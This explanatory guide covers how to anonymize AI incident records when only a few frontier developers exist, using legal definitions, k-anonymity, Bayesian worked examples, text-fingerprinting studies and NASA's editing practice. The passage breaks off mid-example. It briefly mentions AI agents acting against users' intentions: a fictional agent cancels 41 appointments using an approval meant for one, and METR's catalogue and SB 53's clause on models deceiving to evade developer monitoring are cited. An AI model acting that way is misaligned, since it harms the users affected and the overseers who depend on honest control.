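# How to anonymize AI incident records when there are only a few frontier developers

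## What an AI incident record contains and whom it can expose

An AI incident record is a written account of an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or could have done so. Developers, their employees and members of the public send these records to government agencies, databases and research groups, which use them to learn from the event or to hold someone responsible. Many of these recipients promise to anonymize what they publish, which means removing whatever would let a reader work out who the record is about. This is unusually hard with AI because only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, and a reader who follows the industry can often tell them apart without seeing a name.

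The record below is fictional. Italics mark every detail that points to someone.

> On *Tuesday 3 March*, *eight days after our scheduling agent gained access to users' email*, it cancelled *41 appointments* at *a dental clinic in a small coastal town*. The clinic's manager had asked it to *"tidy up next week"* (*conversation attached*). *One patient, who had waited since autumn for oral surgery, missed the operation and spent four nights in hospital with an infection.* *The engineer on the weekend permissions rota had warned about this setting in February.* We *switched the feature off for all customers that evening*.

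| Detail | Whom it points to | Who could make the link |
|---|---|---|
| The date | The firm, the clinic and the patient | Anyone with a news story, a service-status page or a hospital admission to match it against |
| Email access eight days earlier | The firm | Anyone who reads product announcements |
| The evening shutdown | The firm | Every customer who lost the feature |
| The 41 appointments, the clinic and its town | The manager, as the user | Patients, neighbours, the local press |
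| The quoted request and the conversation | The manager, and also the firm | The manager's colleagues; people who know how that firm's model writes |
| The surgery, the infection and the hospital stay | The patient | Family and hospital staff |
| The weekend rota and the February warning | The engineer | Colleagues and managers inside the firm |

The record contains no names, but each marked detail is an indirect identifier. It narrows the anonymity set, meaning all the firms or people who could be the source as far as a given reader knows. The set differs from reader to reader. To the public, the engineer could be anyone in the industry, but the engineer's own manager can identify them from the rota alone.

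### Incidents, near misses and where reports go

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as any event that harmed someone or something, or could have. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. The fictional case would have been a near miss if the clinic's manager had spotted the cancellations in time to restore them. Other definitions are narrower. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reserves "incident" for events that have already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. It uses "hazard" for conditions that may lead to an incident, and "flaw" as the broadest term.

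Most incidents that people can learn from are near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A near miss usually leaves no victim, lawsuit or news story that an outsider could match to the record, which makes it easier to anonymize. But the record tends to describe the developer's own safeguards, which colleagues and competitors know well.

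California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, sets a much higher bar. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
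- harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term that covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

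Only the deception clause covers an event that hurt nobody. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported in September that the law had not covered a hack by OpenAI's systems. Such a high threshold will probably produce few records, and rare events are the easiest to recognize.

In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES. Employees' reports of catastrophic risk go to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass reports on to the Legislature,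 the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own incident-reporting laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Outside government, reports go to developers' web forms, to security coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and to public collections such as the AI Incident Database.

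### What the reports contain

SB 53 requires the state's reporting mechanism to include four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Each item can help identify those involved, even if the report names no one. Readers can match the date to releases and outages. The reasons for qualifying show which of four rare kinds of incident occurred. The description can include any detail the writer chooses. If the incident involved internal use, the witnesses were probably staff, perhaps only those with access to an unreleased model. Developers may also amend a report when they learn more, so a vague record can later become specific.

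Forms for reporting AI flaws collect much more information. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of them. The shortest, which OpenAI runs through the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd, had 7 fields, and the longest, from the research organization MITRE, had 53. Across the 12 forms, the fields included the reporter's name, email and affiliation, the reporter's connection to the system, the time and the geographic or network location of the problem, the groups affected, how the reporter discovered the problem, the steps to reproduce it, and files of evidence. For a chatbot, the evidence is often the conversation.

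Most of the details that identify a source also make a report useful. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the location and the channel through which the user reached the model (website, programming interface or another company's product). They also said that most forms collect only the model's name. FLARE-AI, the reporting system the same researchers built, therefore has optional fields for several of these details and for a session identifier, a code that is meaningless to outsiders but lets the developer retrieve the stored log of one user's session.

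A developer's name can also appear in many places in a single record. Longpre and colleagues print a sample report about an attack that extracted part of OpenAI's models. The company's name appears in the report's title and description, the web address that identifies the system, the system's name and description, and the list of places where the reporter means to disclose the flaw. The file format also embeds a complete copy of the original report, so removing the name from those six visible fields would still leave it in the copy.

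### Who stands to lose

**The reporting firm** is the party that most promises of anonymity are meant to protect. It faces commercial and legal risks if it is identified by competitors, customers, journalists or regulators, several of whom know the industry very well.

**The reporting employee** has most to fear from the employer. Wei and Heim found that a primary reason individuals do not report is fear of being identified and of the reprisals or damage to reputation that could follow. They found that this fear persists even in systems where only the reporter knows who filed. California's SB 53 gives employees limited reassurance by extending whistleblower protection to reports of catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that the penalty for violating that protection is $10,000, while other violations of the act carry penalties of up to $1 million, and that the large developers concerned have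 revenues above $500 million.

**The users** whose conversations are attached to an incident record may have typed in medical, financial or business information without expecting it to end up in a government file. Their legal position depends on data-protection law.

**Third parties who were harmed**, like the patient in the fictional record, may never have used the system and may not know that a record exists. Some would want privacy, and others would want the firm named.

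Hiding one party's identity does not protect the others if a reader can identify them through each other. A reader who knows the firm can narrow the search for the engineer from thousands of people in the industry to the few on a rota. Similarly, a local newspaper that finds the clinic can try to identify the firm by asking the clinic's manager whose software it was.

### Anonymous, confidential and de-identified

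These words describe different arrangements, and promises to reporters often blur them.

An *anonymous* report is one whose source is unknown even to the body that receives it, such as a case submitted to the AI Incident Database without the submitter's name. Of the 12 forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only three allow anonymous reports.

A report is *confidential* if the body that receives it knows its source but does not disclose it. California's scheme works this way. The portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lets developers and the public "confidentially submit" reports. SB 53 exempts those reports from the state's public-records law but requires the state to publish anonymized totals each year.

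A *de-identified* record has had names and other identifying details removed. The standard example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which NASA collects reports from people who work in aviation and removes their identifying details.

A single report can pass through two of these states. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that a neutral third party, bound to each developer by a non-disclosure agreement, should collect private incident information and anonymize it. That party would know which firm had reported. In the terms used here, the report would be confidential and the published record de-identified. The firm would rely on the third party to keep its identity secret and to remove identifying details skillfully.

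### Why anyone offers anonymity

The case for anonymizing incident records rests on developers' incentives to share them. Brundage and colleagues observed that the downsides of sharing an incident fall on the organization that shares it, while everyone who learns from it benefits. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, 2021) added that a developer has even less reason to share if it cannot trust its competitors to do the same, and called this a collective action problem.

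As a made-up example, suppose five developers each have one incident record they could share. Each record is worth $1 million to every other developer and costs the one that shares it $3 million in lost customers, lawsuits and help to rivals. If all five share, each gains $4 million and loses $3 million, for a net gain of $1 million. But a developer that keeps quiet while the others share gains $4 million and loses nothing. Whatever the others do, each developer is $3 million better off keeping quiet, so nobody shares and everyone misses out on the $1 million gain.

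Anonymity lowers the expected cost of reporting. If the firm pays only when readers identify it, and they do so with probability *p*, the expected cost is $3 million × *p*. At *p* = 0.1 that is $300,000, which a well-meaning firm might accept. At *p* = 0.8, which is plausible in a small industry, it is $2.4 million, so the promise of anonymity changes little. Even at *p* = 0, anonymity gives the firm no positive reason to report.

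Experience in other industries fits this. The aviation system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975, but it offered more than de-identification. With certain exceptions, the aviation regulator also cannot use the reports for enforcement. NASA runs a similar confidential program for US railroads, but confidentiality alone did not persuade most companies to join. Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 did.

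Where the law compels reporting, as in California, a firm must file whether or not it expects to stay unnamed, but anonymity might still make its report more candid. A developer has wide latitude over what goes into "a short and plain statement", and companies with a duty to disclose have used such latitude before. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that answered a US safety regulator's requests with confusing language and denied that the problems concerned safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the issues the regulator had found.

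### Learning and accountability

How much anonymity a system should offer depends on whether it is meant for learning, to prevent future incidents, or for accountability, to make someone answer for past ones. Wei and Heim found that systems combining the two are rare because the goals require conflicting designs. Firms will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. But accountability also has benefits. One study Wei and Heim cite found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Anonymous reports are poorly suited to accountability because they may be less reliable and investigators may be unable to ask follow-up questions.

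In the fictional record, another developer could learn most of what it needs from the permission setting and the vague request. A regulator or a court would want the firm's name and, above all, the February warning, because it suggests that the firm knew of the problem. The warning also exposes the engineer. California's scheme does not fit neatly into either learning or enforcement. Reporting is compulsory, but LawAI notes that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

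### How many frontier developers there are

Estimates of the number of frontier developers run from fewer than five to about a dozen, depending on the definition. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. In October 2025, WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) reported that few companies had publicly disclosed passing the 10²⁶ threshold.

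The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power goes into AI models, listed 33 models from twelve developers above that threshold in a table that runs to about mid-2025. Only two of the models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above California's threshold of 10²⁶, and the Claude estimate was speculative. Another eight models, all from OpenAI or Google, had no numerical estimate, so as many as four developers could have had models above California's threshold.

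| Definition | Developers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model above 10²⁵ operations (EU threshold) | 12 | Mid-2025 |
| Trained a model above 10²⁶ operations (California threshold) | 2 by estimate, possibly 4 | Mid-2025 |
| Leading developers whose computing power Epoch AI tracks | 5 | September 2026 |

The five in the last row come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five of the world's top frontier developers and is not presented as a complete list.

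The mid-2025 figures are surely too low by now. An analysis cited on the legal news site JD Supra projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. There would be fewer developers than models, because one company trains many. At the ratio of models to developers in Epoch AI's table, 30 models would come from about eleven developers.

The legal definition may also change. The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update it, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies it covers. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also treat the choice of companies as one of the design decisions California faces in implementing the law.

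Even the largest of these counts is small for anonymization. A reader who knows only that a frontier developer filed a report starts with perhaps five to twelve candidates, whereas a reader of an unnamed railroad's report could start with 800. Most records also include a date and a description, which can help the reader narrow the list.

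## Checking whether the developer can be identified without its name

Before a receiving body publishes a de-identified record, it can check whether a well-informed reader could still name the firm. The check has four steps: listing the anonymity set (the firms the record could describe), listing the indirect identifiers (details that could help a reader work out which firm it is), considering what each kind of reader already knows, and estimating the probability that reader would assign to each firm. Most of the methods were developed to protect people's privacy, and some need to be adapted for companies.

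### The four steps

The first step is to list the anonymity set, which is every firm that a reader could suspect. The scheme that produced the record often narrows this set. Readers can rule out firms below the law's computing threshold if the record comes from California's SB 53 scheme, or firms that never joined if it comes from a voluntary exchange. If twelve companies build frontier models but only five belong to the exchange, the set has five members.

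The next step is to list the indirect identifiers in the text, the attachments and the file properties. These are easy to miss. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes how Massachusetts's insurance commission gave state employees' medical records to researchers and sold a copy to industry, believing the records were anonymous. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and looked up the state's governor. Six voters had his birth date, three of those were men, and of those only he lived in his ZIP code. None of these details would have identified him on its own. For an AI developer, the equivalents of the voter list are product announcements and service-status pages, so someone who follows them closely should read the draft.

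The third step depends on who will see the record. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, asks for whom the data should be anonymous. Its consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), illustrates this with *OC v Commission*, a case about a press release. The EU's Court of Justice noted that press releases go to journalists, including investigative journalists who are better at research than the average person, so it judged from their viewpoint whether the text contained personal data. Journalists also read published incident records, as do the firm's rivals.

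The EDPB suggests first asking whether anyone at all could identify the subject, and considering particular readers' abilities only if the answer is yes. An assessor who starts with particular readers may overlook one who knows more than expected.

In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) uses the idea of a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who searches the internet and press archives, may use AI chatbots, and questions people who might know more. Examples include investigative journalists and industrial spies. The ICO advises considering recorded facts before personal knowledge, because it is easier to find out what is on record than what somebody knows.

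The ICO's guidance does not count an educated guess about a person's identity as a data-protection risk, even if the guess is right. This does not suit companies, because a developer can lose a customer over such a guess. The test for firms therefore has to measure how strong the guess would be.

The fourth step estimates how likely each kind of reader would think it is that each firm is the source. The receiving body should decide beforehand the highest probability it will accept for any firm. Its own staff know the source, so they will find it hard to judge what others would think. It is better to show the draft to outsiders who are bound to secrecy and do not know the source, and ask each of them to divide 100 points among the firms according to how likely each is to be the source. With five firms, a random guess is right a fifth of the time, so the body needs results from a batch of records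 before it can learn much from the success rate.

The body should repeat the test shortly before publication, because it cannot take back a published record. The ICO gives the example of a public authority that released statistics about a programme for three years and refused in the fourth. By then the programme had fewer participants, a high-profile event had given people a reason to look for them, and media reports had supplied more facts to match with the statistics.

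### Why k firms do not mean odds of one in k

The best-known formal standard for this is *k-anonymity*. In Sweeney's definition, a table is *k*-anonymous if every combination of indirect identifiers in it occurs at least *k* times. If *k* is 5, someone who knows all of a person's indirect identifiers will find at least five matching rows.

A single incident record cannot meet this standard because it is a table with one row. Sweeney's related *k-map* fits better because it requires the released information to match at least *k* candidates in the outside world, whether or not they appear in the release. Suppose an editor changes "eight days after our scheduling agent gained access to users' email" to "after an agent's permissions changed". If five firms changed an agent's permissions that spring, the record matches five firms. Sweeney warned that a k-map is hard to verify because the data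 holder must know what outside sources contain, but this is at least feasible with a dozen developers.

If five firms match a record, each has a one-in-five chance of being the developer only if the reader has no reason to favor any of them. But a firm with half the industry's users probably has more incidents than a firm with a twentieth, and some firms report more readily than others. A detail can also be routine for one firm and rare for another, yet both firms count as matches under k-map.

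In *Towards measuring anonymity*, Díaz, Seys and colleagues (2002) modeled anonymous email. The degree of anonymity in their model depends on how evenly the attacker's suspicion is spread over the possible senders, so the number of senders alone does not determine it. They also excluded any sender the attacker controls. A rival developer reading an incident record likewise excludes itself, because it knows whether it filed the report.

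Readers can also learn something damaging without working out which firm filed which record. Sweeney's sample table contains two women with identical indirect identifiers, and both have hypertension. A reader who knows that one of them is in the table learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers. Similarly, if readers know that two firms each filed one record, and both records describe managers ignoring a warning, they know that this happened at both firms.

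The EDPB's draft covers these risks with three criteria. Data are anonymous if they contain no unique combination of details about one individual, nobody can link them to other information about that individual, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about the individual from them. If the data fail any criterion, the assessor must analyze further how likely identification is. When the criteria are applied to firms, a record published alone always fails the first, so the assessor has to concentrate on linkage and inference.

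### A worked example with five firms

Suppose an editor has removed the date, the clinic, the patient and the staff from the fictional dental clinic record. Two clues remain: the agent had recently gained access to email, and the developer switched the feature off for all customers. Five firms could be the source, so before weighing these clues, a reader with no other information would give each firm a 20% chance.

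The reader then estimates each clue's *likelihood* for a given firm, meaning how probable the clue would be if that firm were the source. Firm A announced email access that month and its status page shows a matching shutdown, so both clues fit it well. If the clues are independent, the reader can multiply their likelihoods. The figures below are invented.

| Firm | Email access | Shutdown | Both clues | Public's estimate | Firm B's estimate |
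|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 68% | 82% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 17% | 0% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 11% | 14% |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 3% | 3% |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a firm filed the report is its starting probability times its likelihood, divided by the sum of that product over all firms. The starting probabilities are equal here, so they cancel. The firms' likelihoods for both clues combined add up to 1.06, so firm A's probability is 0.72 ÷ 1.06, or 68%. Firm B knows that it did not file the report, so it can remove its own 0.18 from the sum. For firm B, firm A's probability is then 0.72 ÷ 0.88, or 82%.

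The same two clues would do little to identify firm A in a large industry. Suppose there were 500 firms and the other 499 had an average likelihood of 0.085, the same as the average for B, C, D and E. Their likelihoods would add up to about 42.4, and the probability that the record describes firm A would be 0.72 ÷ 43.1, which is under 2%. An editing rule that works for hospitals or airlines can therefore fail for frontier developers, even if the editor applies it perfectly.

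The table also helps an editor choose what to cut. Without the email clue, only the likelihoods in the shutdown column remain. They add up to 2.0, so the probability that the developer is firm A falls to 40%. Cutting the shutdown clue instead lowers it to 45%. But firm B would still estimate that probability at 57% in the first case and 53% in the second, so a record that is safe enough for the public may not be safe for an exchange whose members are all rivals.

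If, before considering any clues, the public thought firm A was twice as likely as each of the others to have an incident, the estimate would rise from 68% to 81%. Two clues that stem from the same fact, such as the launch of an agent and a press report about that launch, should count as one, because multiplying them exaggerates the result.

Díaz and colleagues summarize such a table in a single number between 0 and 1. They calculate the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the attacker remains, and divide it by the entropy that would result if every candidate were equally likely. For *N* candidates with probabilities *pᵢ*, the degree of anonymity is

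*d* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ* ÷ log₂ *N*.

The public's estimates give *d* = 0.59 and firm B's give 0.43. Díaz and colleagues suggest a minimum of roughly 0.8, but say the right level depends on the system. For a small industry, their measure overstates anonymity. An even split between two candidates scores 1, the maximum, and a split of 75% to 25% still reaches 0.8. A firm that customers think is 75% likely to be responsible would not feel anonymous, so the highest single probability is more useful to report.

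### Dates, features, evaluations and denials

**Release dates** are strong clues because developers announce them. They are weaker clues when other developers release more often, and worthless if every developer always has a recent release. Suppose a record places an incident within ten days after a major release by the true source, and each of four rivals has a one-in-three chance of having had a release in the same ten days. A reader who initially gave the true source a 20% probability would raise it to 43%.

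Product features can rule firms out. If only one company's agent can cancel appointments in a third-party calendar, a record of an agent doing so is very unlikely to involve any other firm. Competitors copy features, so this clue weakens with time. Less visible details, such as the names of an agent's tools in a log, a usage limit or the label of a subscription plan, can be just as distinctive.

**Evaluations**, the tests that developers run on their models, differ between companies, and Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) concede in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that readers may infer a developer's identity from the ones it ran. Some of the vocabulary around the tests would also identify a company almost as surely as its name. OpenAI calls its safety policy the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels", and Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability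 Levels".

**Public denials** are outside the editor's control. If firms B and C both deny that the record is theirs and the public fully believes them, the probability that it is firm A's rises from 68% to 95%. If the public thinks a firm is a quarter as likely to deny a record that is its own as one that isn't, the probability still rises to 86%, even if the public doesn't count A's silence against it. An exchange could ask its members to agree in advance not to confirm or deny that any record is theirs. The agreement would also have to bind the innocent firms, which have the most to gain from breaking it.

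### The wording of a model's output

Records about chatbots and agents often quote what the model wrote, and different companies' models write differently. Researchers call these patterns fingerprints, whereas watermarks are signals that a developer adds on purpose. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) defines fingerprints in generated text as unintended regularities that reveal the source from the output alone, and describes recent methods as good at telling model families apart.

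In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately a classifier could identify which model wrote a response. They gave the same prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and DeepSeek and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained the classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the remaining 1,000. It identified the correct model for 97.1% of the test responses, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

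Both the words and the formatting helped identify which model wrote a text. When Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, a classifier trained and tested on the scrambled text still reached 88.9% accuracy. When they replaced every word with a placeholder and kept only the formatting, such as headings and bullet points, accuracy was 73.1%. Some of the habits were easy to see, such as ChatGPT's preference for "certainly" and "such as" and Claude's for "according to" and "based on".

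*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the fingerprint survives editing, using 799 prompts and one model from each of eight families. Both teams had a language model rewrite the responses.

| Study | Guessing | Original text | Paraphrased | Most heavily edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, five models | 20% | 97.1% | 91.4% | 58.1% (summarized in one paragraph) |
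| Modarres and colleagues, eight models | 12.5% | 81.4% | 71.9% | 55.9% (paraphrased, then stripped of formatting, capitals and punctuation) |

Modarres and colleagues had more candidates, far fewer training examples and a simpler classifier, so the lower figures in the second row do not mean that models have grown more alike. In both studies, accuracy after the heaviest editing was still several times what guessing would achieve.

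Even a summary can reveal the firm when readers combine it with other clues. Suppose a reader of the five-firm record applies a classifier that is right 58.1% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other four firms. If the classifier predicts firm A, the public's estimate that A is the developer rises from 68% to 92%, assuming the wording is independent of the other clues.

Quoting the user's request makes it slightly easier for a reader to identify the developer. A reader who sees "tidy up next week" in a record can send those words to every public chatbot and compare the replies with the record. Modarres and colleagues also tried a method that compares a response with all the candidate models' answers to the same prompt. It identified the source of 83.8% of the original texts and 59.4% of the most heavily edited ones.

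By late 2026, a reader no longer needed to train a classifier to tell which developer's model had written a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 developers write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked frontier models which model had written each text, without giving them a list of candidates or web access. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 97.8% and Gemini 4 Argon for 97.5%. Some of the cues were small, such as the spaces Claude puts around dashes and Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks.

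Text from an unreleased model may still reveal its developer. Opus 5.5 recognized the developer's style in texts from two models that came out after it. The exact version was much harder to identify, and Fable 5.2 named it correctly for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. But a reader who identifies the developer from the wording may be able to work out the version from a date elsewhere in the record.

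The same three models were much less accurate for the other eight developers, at between 12% and 35%. Each model attributed at least 89% of the texts from two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Desai and colleagues note that this fits reports that the Chinese models' developers trained them on Claude's outputs. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues left Grok out of their classifier's training data, the classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. An unnamed record from a smaller developer could therefore lead readers to wrongly blame Anthropic or OpenAI, which could clear themselves only by denying responsibility.

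None of these experiments used incident records, which may quote only a sentence or consist mostly of code and commands. Short quotations are probably safer, because Sun and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the length of the text and leveled off at about 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. However, the first token of a response (a word or part of a word) was enough for about 50% accuracy.

The rest of the record can also identify the developer. If the firm's staff drafted the report with the firm's own model, the description of the incident has that model's style even if it quotes no output. Desai and colleagues also found that frontier models can often name the human author of a text, which puts employees who report incidents at risk.

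The best tools for finding fingerprints in a draft belong to the companies in the anonymity set. If a receiving body sends a confidential draft to one of them, it could disclose the draft to the reporting firm or to a rival. The body could run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on its own computers because the model's weights are public, but the model named the right developer for only 29% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so its failure to recognize the firm is weak evidence that the draft is anonymous. A purpose-built classifier is a better choice for private testing. Sun and colleagues reached 85.5% accuracy with a simple one that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs and can run on an ordinary computer.

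### Two unnamed incidents in METR's catalogue

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, publishes *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, namely Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models) and an OpenAI blog post. It describes the other two as "anonymously shared by companies" that took part in its assessment of February and March 2026.

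The catalogue's description of its sources does not list those companies, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) does. METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the assessment, so the anonymity set has four members. The progress report also mentions incidents that companies privately reported to METR, so METR probably knows who sent the two reports. If so, the reports were confidential, and only the public versions are de-identified.

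With no other information, a reader should assign each of the four companies a 25% chance of being the source of a given incident. A participating company that shared nothing can exclude itself, which raises the chance for each of the others to 33%. METR's use of the plural "companies" suggests that two different companies contributed one incident each, although the wording does not settle it. If so, each of the four has a 50% chance of being one of the two sources, or 67% for each of the other three from the perspective of a company that shared nothing.

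The rest of the catalogue does not improve these estimates. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 24 public incidents, but that count depends on how much each company publishes and on what METR's search found. Neither document shows whether a company with many known incidents is more likely to be the source of the unnamed ones, or less likely because it already publishes its incidents and has less need to share any anonymously. Readers also cannot conclude that companies that shared no incidents had none to share, because METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

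Neither document names the source of the two incidents, but the progress report's list of participants narrows the candidates to four. METR could not have prevented this by editing the catalogue entries more carefully. An organization in its position has to check each record against everything else it has published about the same project.

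## Editing a record to hide the firm and the employee who reported

If a check shows that readers could name the developer, the receiving body can edit the record and check it again. Two American approaches to such editing are well established. NASA edits safety reports from aviation and railroad workers, and a federal health regulation sets a written standard for hiding which hospital or clinician a record describes.

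### How NASA edits aviation reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a near miss that one airline discussed only with its own pilots. The airline's crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and narrowly missed a mountaintop in Virginia. Six weeks later, in December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted such warnings to reach everyone. It asked NASA to collect them because NASA neither investigates nor punishes pilots.

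Each report arrives with an identification strip, the part of the form that holds the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the report within five working days, and NASA combines reports about the same event into one record. An analyst may telephone the reporter to fill gaps. NASA then removes the identifying details, returns the strip to the reporter and destroys the original report. It keeps no copy of the strip, so it can no longer reveal the reporter's name or ask another question. In the terms used here, the report is confidential when it arrives and anonymous once the strip has gone back.

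The editing is fairly simple. NASA's *ASRS Coding Form* (2024) records the month and year of an event but not the day, and gives the time only as one of four six-hour blocks. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes that "Airport ZZZ" replaces real airport names and that only about 7% of reports reach the public database. A reader who knows of an event therefore cannot assume the database contains it.

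These edits do not always hide the event. NICAR's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System README* (2010), a guide for journalists who use the data, mentions journalists who used FAA databases, news coverage and their own sources to get more exact information about entries. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. Both statements can be true, because someone can identify an event from published clues without a leak from NASA's files.

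Pilots have a second protection that does not depend on editing. Besides keeping the reports out of enforcement, the regulator promises in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) not to ask NASA for identities. Accidents and crimes are exceptions, and NASA forwards those reports with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or license suspension when the following conditions hold:

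- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The returned strip is that proof, so a pilot can benefit from reporting even if a reader later works out which flight the record describes.

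### The US patient-safety rule

Hospitals and clinicians can send reports of medical errors to patient safety organizations, which analyze them in confidence. A version of a report can circulate freely if it no longer identifies the provider or the person who reported. The regulation 42 CFR 3.212 sets the standard for this and allows two ways to meet it.

One way to de-identify a record is to have someone with experience in statistical and scientific methods of de-identification determine that the risk of identification is "very small". This expert must consider what an anticipated recipient could work out from the record and other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results.

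The alternative is to remove a set of identifiers, including names, street addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses, license numbers, every place smaller than a state (except some partial zip codes), every part of the incident's date except the year, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The editor must remove the same details for the provider's parent companies, subsidiaries, employers and staff. Even then, the organization cannot treat the record as non-identifiable if it actually knows that the recipient could identify the source.

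An AI receiving body could borrow much of the list. The clause on affiliated organizations is useful because the name of a cloud provider or major investor can reveal a developer. But the list would miss some of the strongest clues about AI firms. For example, the phrase "eight days after our scheduling agent gained access to users' email" contains no date or name, so an editor would catch it only by recognizing it as a unique characteristic or acknowledging that readers could look up the launch.

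The expert standard also needs changing for a small industry. With five possible firms, a blind guess has a one-in-five chance of being right, which is not very small. The expert could instead use the test described earlier to report how far the record raises each firm's probability above one in five.

### One record edited three ways

Suppose the developer in the fictional dental clinic incident adds its engineers' diagnosis to the record. The names of the two tools are invented.

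> The agent must ask before changing more than five appointments. After 90 minutes, our MemoryFold tool shortened the conversation and lost that rule. The agent then cancelled 41 appointments through BatchCalendar, using an approval the manager had given for one. Someone had warned in February that approvals never expire.

A light edit removes roughly what the health regulation lists: the people, the town and the date.

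> This year, eight days after our scheduling agent gained access to users' email, it cancelled 41 appointments at a clinic whose manager had asked it to "tidy up next week". A patient missed an operation and went to hospital. The agent is required to ask before changing more than five appointments, but MemoryFold had lost that rule when it shortened the conversation. The agent used BatchCalendar with an approval meant for one cancellation. An engineer on the permissions rota had warned that approvals never expire. We switched the feature off for all customers that evening.

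For a heavier edit, NASA's railroad reports offer a useful technique. NASA's *Confidentiality* prints a train crew's account before and after editing. The crew had entered a 30 mph zone at 32 mph. The edited version replaces both speeds with letters but notes that the train was 2 mph too fast. It also replaces "Form A restriction" with the more general "Temporary Speed Restriction". The cause, a misjudged braking distance, stays in. The same approach to the AI record gives a medium version:

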